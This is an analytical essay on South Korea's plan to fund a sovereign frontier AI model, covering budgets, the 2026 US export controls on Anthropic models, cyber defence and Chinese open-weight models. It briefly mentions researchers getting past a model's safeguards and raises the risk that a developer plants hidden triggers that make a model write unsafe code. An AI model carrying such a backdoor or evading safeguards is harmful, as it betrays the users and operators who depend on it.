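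The money is still less secure than an ordinary budget item. The Assembly lowered the limit on how much the government can change spending without a vote from 30 percent to 20 percent. If the frontier programme counts as a main spending item of its own, the government could still raise or cut it by about 0.9 trillion won without a vote. The Assembly's budget office also expects the extra tax revenue to stop in 2029. The fund will have 129 trillion won in reserve, which could pay for newer chips after that. But the frontier programme would have to compete for that money with everything else the fund supports.

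In October, Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said the ministry couldn't announce the details until the budget was final. The budget has now passed, so the ministry no longer has its main reason for withholding them. The teams' third-round development ends in less than two months.

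## Does Korea need a frontier model of its own?

Korea could fund its own frontier model, concentrate on good models for Korean industries, or adapt foreign models at home. Officials argue for the first option in three steps: others can cut off Korea's access to the best models, Korea needs models of that quality for cyber defence and research, and weaker models can't do the same work. The US government showed in June 2026 that the first claim was right, but the evidence for the other two is mixed. The argument also gives only weak support to the ministry's target of coming close to China's best open models, because Korea can already download them.

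### What Korea lost in June 2026

In April Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. About 50 took part at first. On 2 June Anthropic announced a large expansion, which had needed US government approval, according to Money Today's *앤트로픽 '글래스윙' 150곳 확대…KISA 참여한다* (2026). The new members included Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which leads South Korea's response to hacking.

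They had access for about ten days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

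Korean users lost relatively little. SBS reported that the Korean members of Glasswing had received access to the model but had not yet made real use of it. People and companies that used Fable 5 lost access, but The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The main harm to KISA and the three companies was a delay in searching their code for flaws.

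Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 of them use it again but kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미국, 2주 만에 미토스5 사용 제한 완화···한국은 여전히 사용 제한될듯*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for Glasswing's international partners, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. iNews24 reported that on 1 July the Korean government and companies had not been told when their access would resume. The public shutdown lasted 19 days, and the Korean members of Glasswing probably waited longer.

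### Could it happen again?

The US government acted partly because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A second reason involved Korea. White House officials told The Washington Post that the organisations with access to Mythos had included a South Korean telecoms company with suspected links to China. Anthropic quickly revoked the company's access, but the discovery badly damaged officials' trust in how Anthropic protected the technology, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. Another dispute over who may use a model could therefore affect Korea even if other allies keep their access.

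Washington also published no rules that would let Korea know what to expect. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that the administration still hadn't released its framework for reviewing new models, and that nobody outside the administration knew whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The June order wasn't the only restriction on access. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved organisations for its first two weeks, and the criteria for approval remained secret. The US government insists in a memo that no AI vendor should be able to cut it off from a model it depends on, but Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that the government had now forced Anthropic to cut off American allies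 in this way.

Koreans drew different conclusions. Ha Jung-woo, the president's former senior secretary for AI, wrote that such cut-offs could happen at any time and that Korea needed its own capabilities for emergencies, while cooperating with others. Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker who once worked at Google, made a narrower case for using domestic models to train specialists and to run services that handle top-secret material, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. For industry, she wanted a competitive market.

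Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, preferred to bargain. He told Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, that no advanced AI can run without semiconductors, so Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to secure its place as a trusted partner. He thought it would be extremely hard for the foundation model project to replace the leading global models. But Samsung and SK hynix, Korea's two big memory-chip makers, were left waiting in late June while American organisations got Mythos 5 back. Two weeks is a short time to judge a bargaining strategy, though, and Korea hadn't visibly tried it. Herald Economy reported that the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic on 18 June to test models for safety and share threat information. The agreement may earn some goodwill, but Anthropic can't overrule the US government.

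A Korean frontier model would still depend on the United States, because the programme plans to train it on 10,000 Nvidia chips. Washington could delay later deliveries of chips or parts, but disabling chips already running in a Korean data centre would be much harder than ordering an American company to close a service, which took one evening. Building a model at home would therefore give Korea more time to respond to US restrictions.

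### Do defenders need the best model?

At the National Assembly's audit on 6 October, Bae said Korea needed the frontier programme to respond to cyber threats and to "address challenges facing humanity that could not previously be solved" (translated by The Korea Times). The second purpose could cover almost any field of research, and officials have said little about which ones they mean. Their security case is more specific. KISA's head told lawmakers on 15 October that Mythos had shown that AI-driven hacking could become a reality, and he also pointed to the use of AI in defence (방, 2026, *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*).

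By then Korea was facing a wave of attacks. Organisations reported 1,019 personal data breaches from January to October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges*. The monthly average rose from about 37 to about 102. Regulators confirmed incidents at 16 financial firms, involving about 100,000 customer records.

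Many of the breaches had ordinary causes. Hackers most often got in through poor access controls, while others used stolen accounts or test servers that nobody had shut down. In the public sector, staff often caused breaches by sending files to the wrong people. In The Korea Times' *Wave of cyber breaches exposes growing risks to Korea's digital economy* (2026), Kim Jin-soo, who chairs the information security industry's association, called for better firewalls, encryption, multifactor authentication and systems for detecting flaws. Most of these measures require money and discipline more than a frontier model.

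Banks provide better evidence for the official view. Korean rules require them to keep their internal systems separate from outside networks, which stops them from using AI services over the internet. In May the Financial Services Commission relaxed the rules for a year, for security work only, and in June it chose ten firms to search for flaws with powerful outside models. It was about to add 15 more on 7 October but postponed the decision because of the hacks. A bank security official told Newspim that stopping AI-assisted attacks without outside AI would be quite difficult.

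Hwang Seok-jin of Dongguk University said in the same report that network separation had limited the damage from the recent attacks. He wanted banks to spend three to six months strengthening their defences before regulators relaxed the rule further. A bank could avoid this trade-off by running a model on its own machines inside the separated network. It could do this with an open-weight model from Korea or anywhere else, but not with the American companies' flagship models, which they sell as online services.

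### Can a weaker model do the job?

The worry is that an attacker with a better model will find flaws that the defender's model misses. As a hypothetical example, suppose the attacker's model can find 60 flaws in a bank's software and the bank's weaker model can find only 40 of them. If the bank fixes all 40, the attacker still has 20 to exploit. With the attacker's model, the bank could have found and fixed all 60.

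But banks don't fix every flaw they find. If this one fixes half, it has 60 − 20 = 40 flaws still open with the weaker model and 60 − 30 = 30 with the stronger one. It would do better to keep the weaker model and fix everything the model finds, which leaves 20. A frontier model is most valuable to organisations that already repair their software quickly, and the causes of this year's breaches suggest that many Korean organisations don't.

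It is also unclear how far ahead the best models are at this work. After the June order, Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted the controls lifted. It also said that the test had not exposed any "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which implies that Mythos has some. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that GLM-5.2, which China's Zhipu AI released in early June, was considered about as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. If that is right, Korean defenders had a substitute during the weeks when they were cut off.

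The government is also developing a specialised cybersecurity model, which Koreans call "K-Mythos". It awarded the project to Naver's consortium in September, and the ministry moved to speed it up after the bank hacks, according to Herald Economy's *금융권 해킹에 과기정통부-KISA 대응체계 강화 총력전* (2026). 김 (2026) reports in *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라...정부가 좋은 고객돼야"* that Kim's association wants to contribute the skills of its roughly 340 member companies. If a specialised model can protect Korean networks, the security case for a general frontier model weakens.

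The original Mythos is evidence that a specialised security model might not be enough. Mythos 5 is Fable 5, a general-purpose model, with some safeguards removed, rather than a small model trained only for security. Finding a subtle flaw means understanding a large program and reasoning through many steps, and the strongest general models are good at both. K-Mythos will build on HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE, which are well behind the frontier, and specialised training may not make up the difference. This seems to be the best argument for a frontier model.

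### The case for smaller models

Most office and factory work doesn't involve hunting for unknown flaws. For routine tasks, a company may care more about what a model costs to run, and the cost depends heavily on size. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Models are commonly stored for use at one byte per parameter. At that size, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory. A B200 chip has about 190, so the weights alone fill four chips, and users' documents need additional memory. Upstage's Solar Open 2 needs two B200s. Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 27B needs 27 gigabytes, so it fits on a single, much cheaper chip, and it scored higher than any Korean entry on the August version of the Intelligence Index.

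A model's speed depends more on how many parameters it uses for each token than on how many it has. K-EXAONE 2.0 uses only 37 billion of its 750 billion, so it isn't as slow as its size suggests. But a factory that checks parts on a moving line, or a bank that scans millions of forms, still has reason to prefer the smallest model that does the job reliably.

Control over data is another attraction. Upstage and the Canadian company Cohere have agreed to sell AI systems that customers in finance, government and manufacturing can run on their own premises, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage, Cohere build AI tailored for national data control*. The systems will combine Upstage's commercial models, Solar Pro and Solar Mini, and its document-reading software with Cohere's tools for building agents. Upstage sells these products alongside its work for the contest. They support the case for specialised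 Korean models, but they don't show that the state needs to pay for large ones.

Electronic Times reported in October that the ministry planned to specialise the contest's models for particular industries. A large model can help even if few customers run it, because developers can train a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. In the contest's evaluations, teams haven't had to show that their models are useful in this way.

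### Who uses the Korean models?

In August the ministry listed early uses of the contest's models beyond Upstage's trials on the Daum portal and on FuriosaAI's chips, and SK Telecom's work in defence and manufacturing. According to OhmyNews, the ministry said the models were being used in semiconductor processes, to analyse court rulings and to search for new materials. It said officials were also using them on the government's internal network and to review research budgets.

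The FuriosaAI work matters for sovereignty because it reduces the need for Nvidia chips to run a model, though not to train one. The rest of the list covers many fields but is harder to judge, because the ministry didn't say how many people used each system, how often, or whether they had previously used something better. The teams also had a reason to start such projects before August, because the judges gave marks for them.

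A larger test is due to begin on 15 December, when SK Telecom, KT and Kakao launch "AI for All", the free public service for which the ministry picked them in August, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's 'AI for all' launches Dec. 15*. In early December the companies were still completing a final review. The service's agents will connect to government systems. People can already get good chatbots from foreign companies, so these links to public services may be the main reason to switch. The number of users who keep coming back after the first weeks will be a more useful measure than the number who sign up.

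Korea has so far been better at producing models than at getting people to use them. In his Facebook post of 30 September, Bae cited Stanford University's AI Index, which counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, the third-highest number in the world. He also admitted there that many Korean workplaces were using Chinese open-weight models, iNews24 reported. He gave no figures, and good ones would be hard to collect because companies can download a model and run it on their own computers without telling anyone. Download counts don't help much, since one download can serve a whole company and many others lead to no lasting use.

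Price is probably a large part of the explanation, and not only in Korea. The American startup Lindy cancelled its Claude subscription, moved entirely to DeepSeek, and said its costs had collapsed. Microsoft and Amazon offer some Chinese models through their cloud services, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. A Korean model has to compete with Chinese models on price and quality, and only some customers will care that it is Korean.

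### Why not adapt a Chinese model?

Sceptics can answer the sovereignty argument by saying that Korea already has models it can control, the open-weight Chinese ones, and that these are better than the models it is paying to develop. The June order worked because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer that publishes its weights can no longer cut off access to them. If Beijing banned AI exports, a Korean company could keep using every Chinese model it had already downloaded. It could also train those models further on Korean documents for a small fraction of what it costs to train one from scratch.

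There are four main replies, of unequal strength.

The first concerns security. Running a Chinese model on a Korean company's own computers doesn't in itself send data to China, but the developer could have trained the model to give bad answers, or write unsafe code, in rare situations that ordinary tests miss. Nobody can read billions of weights to rule that out. This objection is serious for a military system but weak for a shop's customer-service bot. It also applies to American open-weight models, though Korean officials may worry about them less.

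Licences are a smaller problem. Many open models are licensed for commercial use, and a company can check the terms before it starts. A developer can set stricter terms for its next model, but would have trouble withdrawing permission it has already given under a standard open-source licence.

In July, Bae warned that Chinese developers might close their models. Moonshot AI gave some grounds for this worry when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, though it only delayed their release. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, Korea would keep the existing models but miss later improvements. The field moves so fast that those models might be well behind within a year.

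This is a good reason to keep Korean teams that know how to train large models, but a weaker reason to build a new frontier model now. If new Chinese models were no longer available, a skilled team could continue training the last published weights. The contest is already producing such teams for much less money than a frontier model would cost.

Washington might also object to Chinese models. After The Washington Post's report about the telecoms company, a Korean firm that wants access to a future model like Mythos has reason to avoid any apparent Chinese connection. The report didn't specify the suspected links, and officials may not have had AI models in mind. But Lim expects the United States to demand extremely rigorous security from trusted partners, and a domestic model would be easier to defend in a security review.

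### Would 16 trillion won be enough?

Ryu said that a model close to China's best would solve a great many problems, but that giving each company 1,000 GPUs would not be enough to keep up with the frontier. If private investors supplied 11 trillion won, the programme would have about 16 trillion won in total.

The state plans to spend 82 percent of its share on chips, at about 385 million won each. If the whole sum followed the same pattern, it would buy

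$$\frac{0.82 \times 16\ \text{trillion}}{385\ \text{million}} \approx 34{,}000\ \text{chips.}$$

Suppose that each of these is twice as fast as a B200 in training. By the generous estimate used earlier, 1,000 B200s can perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months. The new chips could then do

$$34 \times 2 \times (1.4 \times 10^{25}) \approx 9.5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{operations,}$$

nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the lower efficiency that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K2, the figure falls to about 5.5 × 10²⁶, still slightly above Grok 4. The state's 10,000 chips alone would provide a little under a third of either amount.

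This would probably be enough computing power to match today's Chinese open models, so money is unlikely to be what stops Korea from doing so. In August, Motif came within six index points of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with only 768 B200s. By the same assumptions, the full programme would have almost 90 times as many B200-equivalents.

Matching future models will be harder than matching today's. Development won't start before March 2027, so the finished Korean model will compete with whatever Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek release in late 2027 or afterwards. Those companies have experienced staff and are already at work. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, promised in the summer to catch up with Anthropic's latest model by the end of 2026. The Korean developer must first raise the private money, install the chips and put a team together. Only 25 billion won of the state's share, about half a percent,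 is for training specialists.

Even so, Motif showed that a small Korean team can learn quickly, and the programme would let its successors run many more experiments. They could plausibly produce a model close to the leading Chinese models of a few months earlier. That would be impressive, but it would fall short of the higher aim, reported by Electronic Times, of surpassing the Chinese models.

### What would the money protect Korea from?

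A Korean model equal to China's best would help in some emergencies much more than in others. The table compares such a model with the Chinese open-weight models Korean companies can already download and with the models from the contest.

| Emergency | Chinese models already downloaded | The contest's models | A Korean model equal to China's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts off its models | Keep working | Keep working, but are less capable | Keeps working |
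| Chinese developers stop publishing weights | Keep working, but fall behind unless Koreans train them further | Korean teams can improve them | Korean teams can improve it |
| An army or ministry can't trust a Chinese model | No help | Usable, if good enough | Usable |
| Attackers have a model as good as the best American one | Some help | Less help | Some help |

The new model would add the most in the third case. Defence and intelligence agencies may be unable to use a Chinese model, however good it is, and may not want to send secrets to an American service. That would leave them with the contest's models unless Korea builds a better one. Their needs could justify a large investment, but the government hasn't said which tasks the contest's models are too weak to perform.

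A Korean model would add least in the last case, which officials raise most often. One that only matches China's wouldn't be enough if defenders need a model as strong as Mythos, and defenders who can manage with less can start with the Chinese models now. The ministry could strengthen its argument by testing this. KISA could run the contest's models, the best Chinese ones and an American frontier model on the same Korean software, count the serious flaws each finds, and publish the totals before the state buys any shares.
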